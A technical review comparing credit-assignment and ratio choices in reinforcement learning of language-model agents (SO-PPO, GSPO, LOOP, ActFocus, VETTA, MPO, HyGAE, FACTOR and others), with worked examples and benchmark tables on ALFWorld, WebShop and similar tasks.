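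In text that the model wrote just before a collapse, most of the tokens that PPO clipped were formatting symbols, such as the angle brackets around a search command. These symbols appear in every response, so errors in their updates can accumulate, and a model that stops writing them correctly can no longer search. By step 247, the model was also contradicting itself in its reasoning, describing a symptom as "worsened by eating and improved by eating".

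Li, Elmahdy and colleagues blame both the token ratios and inaccurate advantages. The timing fits either explanation, since the critic became erratic at the same point as the tool calls. The data was also only slightly stale, because their standard settings split each batch into two minibatches.

#### Response-level ratios on their own

The authors then replaced each token's ratio with the geometric mean over its response. This reduced the gradient norm by several orders of magnitude and prevented the explosion. But the success rate still dropped sharply at times, when the gradient norm spiked to between about 1,000 and 2,000.

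The improvement more plausibly comes from diluting extreme ratios than from tighter clipping. When an advantage is negative, PPO's clipping puts no upper limit on the ratio, so a token that has become 50 times as likely gets 50 times the usual gradient. If the other 99 tokens in its response are unchanged, the geometric mean is only 1.04. Tighter clipping is unlikely to be the cause because the range stayed at the usual 0.8 to 1.2, which is extremely wide for a geometric mean. A 100-token response reaches 1.2 only when it has become more than 80 million times as likely.

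SO-PPO gives each token its own advantage, but all the tokens in a response share one ratio, and the gradient of that ratio includes every token. Without clipping, each token is therefore updated with the response's average advantage, and the differences between the tokens' advantages have no effect. MPO avoids this by treating the other tokens' ratios as constants. A comparison between SO-PPO and token-level PPO therefore varies the effective level of credit assignment as well as the ratio.

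#### Clipping-triggered normalisation

To deal with the remaining drops, SO-PPO measures how much gradient clipping has removed from each minibatch. If $C$ is the removed part and $g$ the PPO gradient, the update becomes

$$\frac{g}{\max(\lVert C \rVert,\, 1)}.$$

When clipping has removed a gradient of size 20, SO-PPO divides the update by 20. When the removed gradient is smaller than 1, SO-PPO leaves the update unchanged. The reasoning is that a large removed gradient means the whole minibatch is strongly off-policy, so the gradient that survives clipping is unreliable too. In the paper's token-level run, the removed gradient and the PPO gradient tended to grow together.

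Averaged over three runs, training with both changes remained stable on two question-answering datasets, while token-level PPO collapsed after its peak. SO-PPO also remained stable with four minibatches per batch, a more off-policy setting in which ordinary PPO again deteriorated. Capping the gradient's size delayed PPO's decline but did not prevent it. In a separate comparison, the agent learned faster and reached a higher success rate with a ratio for each response than with one for the whole trajectory.

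SO-GRPO applies the same normalisation to GRPO but keeps its token ratios. It also remained stable, while GSPO deteriorated late in training. Normalisation can therefore stabilise training without a response-level ratio.

The medical experiments support the same conclusion. In these experiments, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned to answer multiple-choice questions using a search tool. The table shows its average accuracy on five benchmarks. An epoch is one pass through the training questions.

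| Method | Level of the ratio | After half an epoch | Within or after one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, trained with PPO | Token | 44.57% | 46.06% (best checkpoint) |
| GSPO | Whole trajectory | not reported | 51.62% |
| SO-PPO | Response | 45.08% | 53.89% |
| SO-GRPO | Token | 50.52% | **55.33%** |

The best and worst of the trained agents both used token ratios. SO-PPO improved on ordinary PPO by 7.8 percentage points, but it used both the response-level ratio and the normalisation, so the table does not show how much each contributed. The PPO baseline was also weak. The same Llama model scored 48.01% without training when it reasoned step by step.

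The final experiment used AReaL, an asynchronous system, to train a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Over three seeds, PPO, GSPO and SO-PPO improved at a similar rate at first. PPO later deteriorated and GSPO finished with lower training accuracy, while SO-PPO kept improving. If the model solves each problem in a single response, SO-PPO and GSPO use the same geometric mean, so the difference between them must come from something else, such as the normalisation, the critic or the clipping range.

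### The case for token ratios

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue for the opposite choice in robot training. *AcceRL* describes an asynchronous system for models that turn camera images and instructions into movement tokens. The robot executes these tokens in chunks, which correspond to a language agent's responses.

AcceRL computes a separate ratio for each token rather than one for the whole chunk, because the product of many probabilities is extremely small and the resulting ratio fluctuates wildly. Clipping can then remove the whole chunk's gradient because of a few outlying tokens. AcceRL also does not average within an action, since this would blur the learning signals of individual tokens.

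Software can handle the small probabilities by adding logarithms instead of multiplying, but this does not prevent the loss of gradient shown in the second row of the earlier table. AcceRL reached success rates of 98.8% to 100% on four sets of simulated robot tasks, but Lu and colleagues report no comparison between token and chunk ratios, so these scores are weak evidence of which is better. Unlike a language model's token ratios, AcceRL's depend only on the robot's observation and not on the earlier tokens in the chunk.

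AcceRL also replaces hard clipping, which can discard too much of the very stale data in an asynchronous system. It multiplies each token's contribution by

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\log \rho}{\sigma}\right)^2\right),$$

which falls smoothly as the ratio moves away from 1. With $\sigma = 0.2$, the value in several of the experiments, this factor is 0.66 for a ratio of 1.2 and 0.13 for a ratio of 1.5. For the product of 2.70 in the 100-token example, it would be about 0.000004. Softer clipping therefore would not rescue the product ratio for long responses. Unlike PPO's rule, the factor also weakens updates that would bring a ratio back towards 1.

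#### LOOP on AppWorld

*Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (2025) provides a direct comparison and introduces LOOP. Its agent works on everyday tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, by writing and running Python code over many turns. Like GRPO, LOOP compares several attempts at each task instead of training a critic. Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, which is the attempt's reward minus the average reward of the others.

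The authors tried three versions with different ratios:

| Ratio | Tasks completed on the standard test set |
|---|---|
| One per token | **71.3%** |
| One per turn | 64.1% |
| One per trajectory | 53.3% |

Token ratios scored highest, by 7.2 percentage points. The authors found that turn and trajectory ratios were unstable and often fell outside the clipping range. The order of the scores fits this explanation, because a ratio that covers more tokens is more likely to leave the range, and clipping it then removes the gradient from more tokens.

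This result is strong evidence against raw products in LOOP's setting, where every version used the same kind of advantage. It is not evidence against the geometric means in GSPO and SO-PPO, which vary far less. It does, however, conflict with the MPO experiments, where a product over each response did better than token ratios. Unlike LOOP, MPO has a critic and gives different tokens different advantages, and the experiments also used different tasks, models and amounts of stale data. These differences could matter, so the best level for the ratio may depend on the rest of the method.

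Another option is to reduce the amount of stale data. Pu and colleagues, whose 14-billion-parameter agent later completed 86.9% of tasks on the same AppWorld test set, object to reusing old trajectories because doing so trains the agent on behaviour that is no longer its own. With completely fresh data, all three versions of LOOP would make the same update, but the agent would have to collect new trajectories before every step.

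## How reasoning tokens and response length weight the update

Whichever ratio PPO uses, the way it averages the loss determines how much each token counts. Most of an agent's tokens are reasoning. In *Resolving Action Bottleneck*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens that Qwen2.5 models wrote in four environments before training. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, commands made up 3.9% of a 3-billion-parameter model's tokens. Across all environments and model sizes, the share ranged from 2.6% to 15.3%. If every token has the same weight, about 96% of the weight in that model's Sokoban update falls on text that the environment never executes.

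The imbalance in the gradient can be even larger, because tokens with a probability near 1 produce very small gradients, and a command is often nearly certain once it appears in the reasoning. *Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models as Decision-Making Agents via Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Bai and colleagues, 2024) reports log-probabilities for both kinds of token in agents that work from images. In a card game where the agent builds a formula equal to 24, the log-probabilities of the reasoning tokens summed to −37.6 on average, and those of the command tokens to 0.0 after rounding. In ALFWorld, the sums were −20.3 and −0.4.

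### Three ways to average the loss

Suppose two responses, one with 20 tokens and the other with 400, have the same advantage, and every token's gradient is the same size. The table shows each response's share of their combined gradient.

| Averaging rule | 20-token response | 400-token response |
|---|---|---|
| Over all tokens in the batch | 4.8% | 95.2% |
| Within each response, then over responses | 50% | 50% |
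| Within each trajectory, if both are in the same one | 4.8% | 95.2% |
| Within each trajectory, if each is a whole trajectory | 50% | 50% |

The choice of rule affects how much commands count, even though no rule in the table treats reasoning and commands differently. If both responses end in an eight-token command, commands get 3.8% of the weight when the average is over all tokens. Averaging within each response raises this to 21%, almost all of it from the short response.

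Earlier work reviewed in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) reports that, in single-response training, averaging within each response favours short correct answers and penalises long wrong ones too little. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, averages over all tokens for this reason. Eight of the nine agent-training methods listed in *ARLArena* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also average over all tokens. This keeps the direction of the plain policy gradient, whereas the other two rules can change it.

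For agents, length often depends on the outcome. *EviRover* (2026) points out that extra searches and unsuccessful attempts make a trajectory longer. GRPO's advantages sum to zero over a group of trajectories, but if the failed ones are longer, averaging over all tokens gives the negative advantages more weight. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), a critic-free method for agents, averages within each trajectory, which gives every trajectory equal weight.

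*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) measured the effect by applying both rules to the same batches from an agent's training. Credit averaged over all tokens was negative in 80.8% of batches, compared with 8.2% when averaged within trajectories.

#### When failures run longer than successes

*Outcome-Mass Alignment* (Zhang, Huangfu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ALFWorld. One attempt succeeded after 14 turns and 1,663 tokens, and another failed after 50 turns and 6,446 tokens. An average over all tokens gives the failure 79.5% of the weight.

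Their software stores every turn as a separate training example, which creates a second imbalance. If it computes GRPO's group mean over these examples, the failed attempt counts 50 times and the successful one 14 times, so the mean reward is 0.22 instead of 0.5. The table combines the two ways of computing the mean with two ways of averaging the loss. The net credit is calculated for this pair of attempts, with rewards of 1 and 0 and without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The success rates are from Zhang and colleagues' training runs.

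| Group mean counts each outcome | Loss average | Net credit for the pair | ALFWorld success, 1.5B model | ALFWorld success, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once per turn | Over all tokens | −0.01 | 73.4% | 74.2% |
| Once per trajectory | Over all tokens | −0.29 | 38.3% | 61.7% |
| Once per turn | Within each trajectory | +0.28 | 76.6% | 77.3% |
| Once per trajectory | Within each trajectory | 0 | **82.8%** | **81.2%** |

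In the first row, the two imbalances nearly cancel. Correcting only the group mean removes this accidental balance, and the agent did much worse.

The second row does poorly even though it is also the closest to the plain policy gradient. On fresh data, adding the same credit to every token leaves the expected gradient unchanged. In a small batch, though, negative credit lowers the probability of the tokens the agent sampled and raises the probability of the alternatives, including nonsense. This noise may do more harm than the bias from averaging within trajectories.

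On WebShop, where successful and failed attempts are closer in length, making both changes raised the smaller model's success rate from 65.6% to 70.3% but lowered the larger model's from 64.8% to 57.0%. The case for averaging within trajectories is therefore strongest when failed attempts run much longer than successful ones. These comparisons, like those in the table, used one training run per setting.

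### ActFocus: more weight for commands

A training algorithm can also give reasoning and command tokens different weights directly. He, Zhu and colleagues do this in ActFocus, which multiplies each token's clipped loss by

$$w_t = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{for reasoning tokens}, \\ 1 + \beta\,\text{sigmoid}\left(\dfrac{E_t - \mu_E}{\sigma_E}\right) & \text{for command tokens}, \end{cases}$$

and divides the total by the sum of the weights. The main experiments use $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.5$. A reasoning token then has a weight of 0.1 and a command token a weight between 1 and 1.5. With the Sokoban proportions, this raises the commands' share of the weight from 3.9% to about a third.

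The energy $E_t$ is meant to measure uncertainty. It comes from a frozen copy of the original model, which computes a logit $f_{t,v}$ for every possible next token $v$:

$$E_t = -\log \sum_v \exp(f_{t,v}).$$

ActFocus compares each command token's energy with the mean $\mu_E$ and standard deviation $\sigma_E$ over all the command tokens in the batch, and gives more weight to tokens with higher energy. Energy is not strictly a measure of uncertainty, because adding 5 to every logit lowers the energy by 5 but leaves all the probabilities the same.

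To justify the weights, He, Zhu and colleagues ran several attempts at each Sokoban task. The average energy of the command tokens correlated at 0.54 with how much the rewards varied between attempts, while the average energy of the reasoning tokens had almost no correlation. Command energy can therefore help identify tasks on which the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. But this correlation is across tasks, so it does not show which tokens caused an attempt to succeed or fail.

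#### Results with PPO and GRPO

The experiments cover Sokoban, 4×4 Sudoku, WebShop and FrozenLake, in which the agent must cross slippery ice without falling into holes. The table shows success rates at the end of training. For WebShop, success means buying a product that matches the instructions. The paper gives no final GRPO scores for the smaller models.

| Task and model size | PPO | PPO with ActFocus | GRPO | GRPO with ActFocus |
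|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 3B | 26.2% | **37.5%** | 0.0% | **23.2%** |
| Sokoban, 0.5B | 12.5% | **34.0%** | – | – |
| FrozenLake, 3B | 16.6% | **27.0%** | **12.5%** | 6.8% |
| FrozenLake, 0.5B | 5.1% | **15.6%** | – | – |
| Sudoku, 1.5B | 81.2% | **95.7%** | 15.8% | **79.5%** |
| Sudoku, 0.5B | 16.2% | **81.4%** | – | – |
| WebShop, 3B | 22.7% | **36.7%** | 14.1% | **51.6%** |
| WebShop, 1.5B | 9.8% | **26.6%** | – | – |

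ActFocus improved PPO in all eight settings with the same values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so tuning for each task can't explain the gains. Many of the baselines were weak, though. The largest gain with PPO, 65.2 percentage points, was on a Sudoku run in which ordinary PPO barely learned.

ActFocus improved GRPO's results mostly by preventing a late collapse. On Sudoku, ordinary GRPO peaked at 70.9% and then fell to 15.8%, while GRPO with ActFocus peaked at 80.9%. The two runs were 10 points apart at their peaks and 63.7 points apart at the end. PPO showed the same pattern on Sokoban with the smallest model. The ordinary run peaked at 43.6%, slightly above the 40.4% peak with ActFocus, but then lost most of its gains.

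The paper also reports inconsistent WebShop results for PPO with the 3B model. It lists a final score of 36.7% with ActFocus but a peak of 30.5%, and a peak cannot be lower than the final score.

A further test on WebShop varied $\beta$ for this model. With $\beta = 0$, which gives all command tokens the same weight, success was 29.7%, compared with 22.7% for ordinary PPO. Half of the 14-point gain therefore came from reducing the weight of reasoning, and the other half from weighting command tokens by energy. Success rose to 39.8% at $\beta = 1$ but fell to 25.4% at $\beta = 2$. Replacing energy with entropy gave 30.9%, hardly better than equal weights. With 256 tasks per score, the standard error is about 3 points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

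### Other weighting rules

#### Scaling down the reasoning's log-probability

Zhai and colleagues had already reduced the weight of reasoning in 2024. Their agent treats each response as one action for PPO, but computes its log-probability as

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = \lambda \log p(\text{reasoning} \mid s) + \log p(\text{command} \mid s, \text{reasoning}),$$

where $\lambda$ is a weight and has nothing to do with the $\lambda$ in GAE. In a task where the agent moves a number towards a target, values from 0.3 to 0.5 worked, but training failed at 0.7 and above and at 0.1 and below.

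This rule changes the probability ratio as well as the gradient. If 100 reasoning tokens each become 1% more likely, the response's ratio is 2.70 with $\lambda = 1$ but only 1.35 with $\lambda = 0.3$. Part of the benefit may therefore come from less clipping. ActFocus avoids this ambiguity because it applies its weights after clipping.

#### ResT: weights for the parts of a tool call

*ResT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides a response into format tags, tool names, tool parameters and reasoning. Parts with lower average entropy start with higher weights, which favours the structured parts of a tool call over reasoning. During training, the weight of format tags falls while the weights of parameters and reasoning rise. This is meant to teach the agent to write valid calls before it refines its reasoning.

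Lin and colleagues derive the entropy rule by minimising an upper bound on the gradient's variance. They also state that the weighted gradient remains unbiased, but this is generally false. Weighting tokens differently changes the expected gradient, unless the tokens with reduced weight contribute nothing to it on average.

ResT beat GRPO at all four model sizes on the multi-turn tasks of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use. The largest gap was with a 4-billion-parameter model, which scored 50.4% with ResT and 41.6% with GRPO. But the model scored 48.0% before training, so most of the gap came from GRPO lowering its score. Training split each conversation into single turns and rewarded each call for matching a reference answer, so the results may not carry over to agents that receive one reward at the end.

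#### EMPG: weights for whole responses

*Harnessing Uncertainty* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces entropy-modulated policy gradients (EMPG), which set one weight for each response. EMPG averages the entropy of the response's tokens and multiplies the trajectory's advantage by a factor that is larger when this average is low. It therefore reinforces confident responses more after a success and discourages them more after a failure. It also adds a bonus if the agent's next response has low entropy. Every token in a response gets the same adjustment, so the reasoning tokens' share of the weight within the response doesn't change.

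Adding EMPG to GRPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter agent's success rate on ALFWorld from 65.6% to 73.7%, and adding it to DAPO raised the rate from 80.8% to 88.1%, averaged over three seeds. On search tasks with a 32-billion-parameter model, the average score was 62.0 with DAPO alone, 63.7 with the scaling, 64.2 with the bonus and 65.3 with both, so the scaling explains only part of the improvement.

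### Does less weight on reasoning remove useful signal?

The main objection to reducing the weight of reasoning is that reasoning often determines the command. Suppose a Sokoban agent reasons that it should push the box "right", choosing that word with probability 0.5, and then writes the command "Right" with probability 0.99. The gradients with respect to the chosen tokens' logits are 0.5 for the word in the reasoning and 0.01 for the command. If the push was a mistake, training has to change the reasoning.

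ActFocus reduces this signal but does not remove it. With weights of 0.1 and 1.25, the two gradients become 0.05 and 0.0125, so the gradient for the word in the reasoning is still four times as large. If $\alpha$ were 0, only the 0.0125 would remain, and training could hardly change the agent's choice directly. This may also be why Zhai and colleagues' agent failed to learn when $\lambda$ was 0.1 or less, since its commands were almost certain once the reasoning was written.

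The ablations mostly support keeping some weight on reasoning:

- With ActFocus, the best $\alpha$ was 0.1 on Sokoban and 0.3 on WebShop, where $\alpha = 0$ eventually made training collapse. He, Zhu and colleagues suggest that shopping requires the agent to keep improving how it rewrites searches and compares products.
- With ResT, removing the gradient from reasoning lowered accuracy on API-Bank, another test of tool use, at all three model sizes tested. For the 8-billion-parameter model it fell from 70.7% to 66.3%.

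The ResT ablation is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing another factor that should have almost no effect lowered the same model's accuracy even further, to 64.2%. That factor shrinks all rewards as training proceeds, but in the published formulas it cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Either the code differs from the formulas, or scores can vary by several points between runs.

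### Why a weight cannot replace an advantage

A positive weight changes the size of a token's update but not its direction. When a bad purchase follows a good search, GRPO with ActFocus discourages the search command more strongly than the reasoning around it. A good critic could instead give the search a positive advantage. With PPO, ActFocus keeps the critic's advantages, so a weight can also amplify the critic's mistakes.

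*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses uncertainty to change the advantage itself. Its method, GACA, combines the trajectory's advantage with one for the individual turn. It calculates the turn's advantage by comparing what happened after the agent saw the same observation in different attempts. The less likely the response was compared with others in the trajectory, the more weight the turn's advantage gets. For example, if the trajectory's advantage is −1 and the turn's is +1 with 75% of the weight, the combined advantage is +0.5, so training makes the response more likely even though the attempt failed.

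On ALFWorld, a 1.5-billion-parameter agent trained with GACA reached a success rate of 96.9%, compared with 93.1% for the best fixed mixture. Shuffling the uncertainty scores among the turns of each trajectory lowered the success rate to 88.5%. This drop suggests that it matters which turns get more of their own credit, although GACA had only one training run at this model size. GACA gives every token in a turn the same advantage, so it does not separate the command from the reasoning that led to it.

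## Combining credit for turns with credit for tokens

Unlike GACA, some methods first assign credit to the whole response and then vary that credit across its tokens. The reward propagates back over only a few turns, but the decisive word of a command can still get more credit than the words around it.

### ArCHer and VAGEN

*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and Kumar, 2024) pairs a critic that evaluates complete utterances with a policy that learns token by token. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hybrid Advantage Estimation with Unified Critic for VLM Agentic Reinforcement Learning* that such hierarchical methods are complex and require a lot of computation.

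Bi-Level GAE, the method in *VAGEN*, needs only one critic and runs GAE twice.

1. The first pass treats each response as one step. It compares the critic's prediction at the end of a response with its prediction at the end of the next one:

$$\delta_k = r_k + \gamma_{\text{turn}} V(\text{end of response } k+1) - V(\text{end of response } k), \qquad A_k^{\text{turn}} = \delta_k + \gamma_{\text{turn}}\lambda_{\text{turn}} A_{k+1}^{\text{turn}}.$$

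2. The second pass works backwards through the tokens of each response. The last token receives $A_k^{\text{turn}}$. Each earlier token receives a share of the next token's advantage, plus the change in the critic's prediction that followed it, minus a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

Suppose a response consists only of the command "go to fridge 1", with one token per word. The critic predicts 0.4 until the agent has written "fridge", and 0.6 after that. By the end of the next response, the prediction is 0.8. With no reward yet, $\lambda_{\text{turn}}$ set to 0 and the other factors set to 1, the turn's advantage is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The last token, "1", receives this 0.2. "Fridge" receives 0.4, which is the turn's advantage plus the 0.2 rise in the prediction after "fridge" was written. The second pass also assigns 0.4 to "to" and "go".

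The first pass measures little about the response itself, because the critic's prediction at the end of a response already reflects what the agent wrote. With a perfectly accurate critic, the turn's advantage would average zero whatever the response. Only the second pass credits the choice of the fridge, and it also raises the response's average credit from 0.2 to 0.35.

Bi-Level GAE and an extra reward together raised the average score of a 3-billion-parameter model that works from images from 0.76 to 0.82 across five tasks. The extra reward came from a language model that checked the agent's descriptions of the scene. Four of the tasks used both changes, so their results do not show how much Bi-Level GAE contributed. On the fifth, reproducing pictures as drawing code, only the advantage estimation changed, and the score rose from 0.78 to 0.79. In the ablations, Bi-Level GAE alone gave large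 but inconsistent gains, and it could make training unstable when intermediate rewards were sparse or inaccurate.

### The centred rule in VETTA and MPO

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues and Ren and colleagues independently published nearly the same rule for combining the two levels. VETTA and MPO both run GAE once over turns and once over tokens. Token $j$ of response $k$ then receives the credit

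$$\hat{A}_{k,j} = A_k^{\text{turn}} + \alpha\left(A_{k,j}^{\text{token}} - \bar{A}_k^{\text{token}}\right),$$

where $\bar{A}_k^{\text{token}}$ is the mean of the token advantages in that response and $\alpha$ sets the size of the token term. Averaging over the response's $L$ tokens gives

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\hat{A}_{k,j} = A_k^{\text{turn}} + \alpha\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}A_{k,j}^{\text{token}} - \bar{A}_k^{\text{token}}\right) = A_k^{\text{turn}}.$$

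The token term can therefore move credit between tokens but can't change the average. Both papers also show that, among all credits with this average, these credits are the closest to the scaled token advantages in squared distance.

VETTA runs its token-level GAE to the end of the trajectory with $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, while MPO stops at the end of the response and uses a $\lambda$ of 0.95. The difference is smaller than it looks, because subtracting the mean removes anything that all the tokens in a response share. In VETTA this includes the return $G$:

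$$A_{k,j}^{\text{token}} - \bar{A}_k^{\text{token}} = (G - V_{k,j}) - (G - \bar{V}_k) = \bar{V}_k - V_{k,j}.$$

Here $V_{k,j}$ is the critic's prediction before token $j$, and $\bar{V}_k$ is the mean of these predictions over the response. With a token-level $\lambda$ of 1, MPO's term would have the same form.

The table applies the rule to "go to fridge 1" with $\alpha = 1$. The next response starts with a prediction of 0.6, so with a turn-level $\lambda$ of 0, the turn's advantage is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The agent later makes a mistake and receives no reward.

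| Token | Prediction before it | Token advantage, $\lambda = 1$ | Centred rule, $\lambda = 1$ | Direct addition, $\lambda = 1$ | Centred rule, token $\lambda = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| go | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.25 | −0.2 | 0.15 |
| to | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.25 | −0.2 | 0.15 |
| fridge | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.25 | −0.2 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.05 | −0.4 | 0.15 |
| **Average** | 0.45 | −0.45 | **0.2** | **−0.25** | **0.2** |

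Adding the two advantages without centring penalises a good move for a later mistake. The centred rule avoids this, but with $\lambda = 1$ it gives "go" and "to" as much credit as "fridge", because the term depends on the prediction before each token and not on how the prediction changed after it. With $\lambda = 0$ only "fridge" gets extra credit, but every small error in successive predictions directly affects the update.

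Token terms that add up to zero leave the average unchanged, but Chen and colleagues point out that they can still change the overall gradient, and therefore the model, because different tokens have different gradients.

#### One critic output or two

VETTA discounts by 0.95 per turn but not per token, so its turn value and token value are different quantities. If a reward of 10 is certain to arrive ten turns later, the turn value should be about 6 and the token value 10. The critic therefore has two outputs on a shared network, each with its own training target. With a 1.5-billion-parameter agent, this design reached 93.6% success on ALFWorld and 72.8% on WebShop. A single output trained on both targets reached 91.4% and 65.0%, and two separate critics reached 89.3% and 58.4%.

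MPO does not discount at all, so the turn value is simply the token value before the first word, and one output is enough.

#### Why MPO needs a stop-gradient

VETTA keeps PPO's usual token ratios, while MPO uses the ratio $\rho_k$ of the whole response. Without a stop-gradient, the gradient for a response would be

$$\nabla_\theta\left(\rho_k \sum_{j}\hat{A}_{k,j}\right) = \rho_k\left(\sum_{i}\hat{A}_{k,i}\right)\sum_{j}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(w_{k,j}),$$

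where $\pi_\theta(w_{k,j})$ is the probability of token $j$ given the text before it. The centred terms add up to zero in the first sum, so all four tokens in the example would get 0.8.

MPO therefore gives each token its own version of the ratio,

$$\tilde{\rho}_{k,j} = \rho_{k,j}\;\text{sg}\left[\prod_{i \neq j}\rho_{k,i}\right].$$

The operator sg (stop-gradient) leaves a number unchanged but makes the software treat it as a constant when computing gradients. The value of $\tilde{\rho}_{k,j}$ is still the full response ratio, but its gradient is only $\rho_k \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(w_{k,j})$. With $\rho_k = 1$, "fridge" keeps its credit of 0.25 and "1" keeps its credit of 0.05.

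Clipping can still distort the average. Suppose four tokens have credits of 0.15, 0.15, −0.05 and −0.05, which average 0.05, and the response's ratio has risen above the upper limit. Clipping removes the gradient of the two positive tokens but not of the two negative ones. The remaining gradient lowers the response's probability even though its average credit is positive.

### VETTA's credit ablation on WebShop

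Chen and colleagues tested the parts of the rule with the 1.5-billion-parameter agent on WebShop. Success means a perfect purchase, while the task score also gives partial credit. Both combined rules use $\alpha = 3$.

| Credit given to the policy | Values the critic learned | Success rate | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn plus centred token | Both | **72.8%** | 83.6 |
| Turn plus token, added directly | Both | 55.0% | 79.0 |
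| Token only | Both | 67.4% | **84.9** |
| Turn only | Both | 59.8% | 74.5 |
| Token only | Token | 44.8% | 56.8 |
| Turn only | Turn | 68.0% | 84.5 |

Centring raised success by 17.8 points over direct addition. With $\alpha = 3$, however, direct addition lets the token advantages outweigh the turn's advantage. In the example above, it would give the good move an average credit of −1.15 instead of 0.2. A smaller $\alpha$ might have narrowed the gap.

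The last four rows, from the earlier comparison of critics, show that the critic's training matters as much as the rule. Training the critic to learn both values instead of one raised the result for token-only credit by 22.6 points and lowered the result for turn-only credit by 8.2. When the critic learns both values, the centred rule beats turn-only credit by 13.0 points. It beats the turn-only agent whose critic learns one value by 4.8 points, a gap that could be chance because each row comes from a single training run. That agent also has a slightly higher task score.

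The result also depends on $\alpha$. In a separate test averaged over three evaluation seeds, raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 2 to 3 increased WebShop success from 59.7% to 65.7% to 73.8%, but reduced ALFWorld success from 91.9% to 89.1% to 79.8%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the results of actions already signal progress clearly in ALFWorld, while searching for and selecting products benefit more from distinctions between tokens. With $\alpha = 1$, though, the centred rule did no better than turn-only credit on WebShop.

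### MPO's scores

Ren and colleagues trained models of 4 and 30 billion parameters separately on search, tool-use and automation tasks. MPO had the highest score on all nine measures at both sizes. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter agent's single-attempt success rate on three sets of search questions. PPO and SAO use token-level credit throughout.

| Method | BrowseComp-Plus | GAIA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
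| PPO | 40.9% | 31.7% | 7.2% |
| SAO | 43.8% | 35.6% | 8.2% |
| MPO, $\alpha = 0$ (no token term) | 41.8% | 34.2% | 7.9% |
| MPO, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 44.1% | 37.2% | 8.3% |
| MPO, $\alpha = 1$ | **48.1%** | **39.5%** | **9.9%** |
| MPO, $\alpha = 2$ | 45.1% | 37.1% | 8.1% |
| MPO, $\alpha = 1$, with token ratios | 45.7% | 36.4% | 8.9% |

Removing the token term lowered MPO's score on BrowseComp-Plus by 6.3 points, and MPO then scored below SAO on all three sets. Replacing the response ratio with token ratios lowered the score by 2.4 points, so the token term accounts for more of the gain than the response ratio does.

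Each setting had one training run, and Ren and colleagues report its best checkpoint. Some other ablations suggest how much scores vary by chance. Raising the turn-level $\lambda$ from 0.80 to 0.85 reduced the BrowseComp-Plus score by 1.7 points, while lowering $\lambda$ to 0.60 reduced it by only 0.6. A difference of one or two points may therefore mean little, but the effect of the token term is several times larger.

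The advantage was smaller elsewhere. With the larger model, MPO beat the next-best method by 3.6 points on BrowseComp-Plus, 3.8 on GAIA and 0.1 on HLE. On AutomationBench, its lead was 1.3 points with the smaller model and 0.8 with the larger.

### HyGAE: a weighted average without centring

HyGAE, the method of Zhang and colleagues, takes a weighted average of the two advantages,

$$\hat{A}_{k,j} = w A_k^{\text{turn}} + (1-w) A_{k,j}^{\text{token}},$$

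and trains a single critic on the same mixture of turn-level and token-level returns. The token advantages can therefore change a response's average credit. The paper proves that any $w$ gives the same expected gradient when the advantages are exact. For this, the turn's discount has to equal the token discount raised to the length of the response. With a discount below 1, longer responses then delay the reward more, which is the problem that POAD was designed to remove.

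The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter model that takes images as input. The table shows success rates for different weights, including an average over four robot-arm tasks.

| Task | $w = 0$ (token only) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | $w = 1$ (turn only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 59% | 64% | **83%** | 78% | 38% |
| FrozenLake | 72% | 76% | **80%** | 73% | 70% |
| Robot arm | 98% | 73% | **100%** | 73% | 25% |

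Equal weights did best on all three, so direct addition can work well when neither advantage dominates. Centring is therefore less likely to be essential, and the large $\alpha$ is more likely to have hurt direct addition in VETTA's test.

The pattern is uneven, however. On the robot-arm tasks, the mixtures on either side of 0.5 did much worse than token-only credit. Repeated runs of token-level PPO on Sokoban had a standard deviation of 21 points, so a single run is weak evidence. The turn-only figures are identical to Turn-PPO's results in *VAGEN*, so they probably come from that paper rather than a new run.

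### FACTOR: multiplying instead of adding

*How Much, Then Where* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes FACTOR, which multiplies each command's credit by token weights that are never negative and average 1. If a command has a credit of 0.2 and its four tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.5, 2.5 and 0.5, the tokens receive 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1, which still average 0.2. No token can receive credit with the opposite sign to its command's. VETTA and MPO allow opposite signs, so they can discourage one word of a good response.

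FACTOR also gets its two kinds of credit from different sources. To credit commands, it returns to one or two saved points in each trajectory, runs four continuations from each, and trains a value predictor on the results. A command's credit is the reward plus the change in predicted value. To divide that credit among the command's tokens, FACTOR scores the command with a frozen copy of the policy that is given the environment's reply. Tokens that become more likely with this hindsight get more weight if the command was good, and tokens that become less likely get more weight if it was bad. Reasoning tokens receive neither kind of credit, only the advantage of the whole trajectory.

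The table shows success rates for a 7-billion-parameter agent, averaged over three training runs.

| Version | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTOR | 92.0% | **82.4%** | **48.9%** |
| Equal weights for all tokens in a command | **92.2%** | 80.8% | 46.8% |
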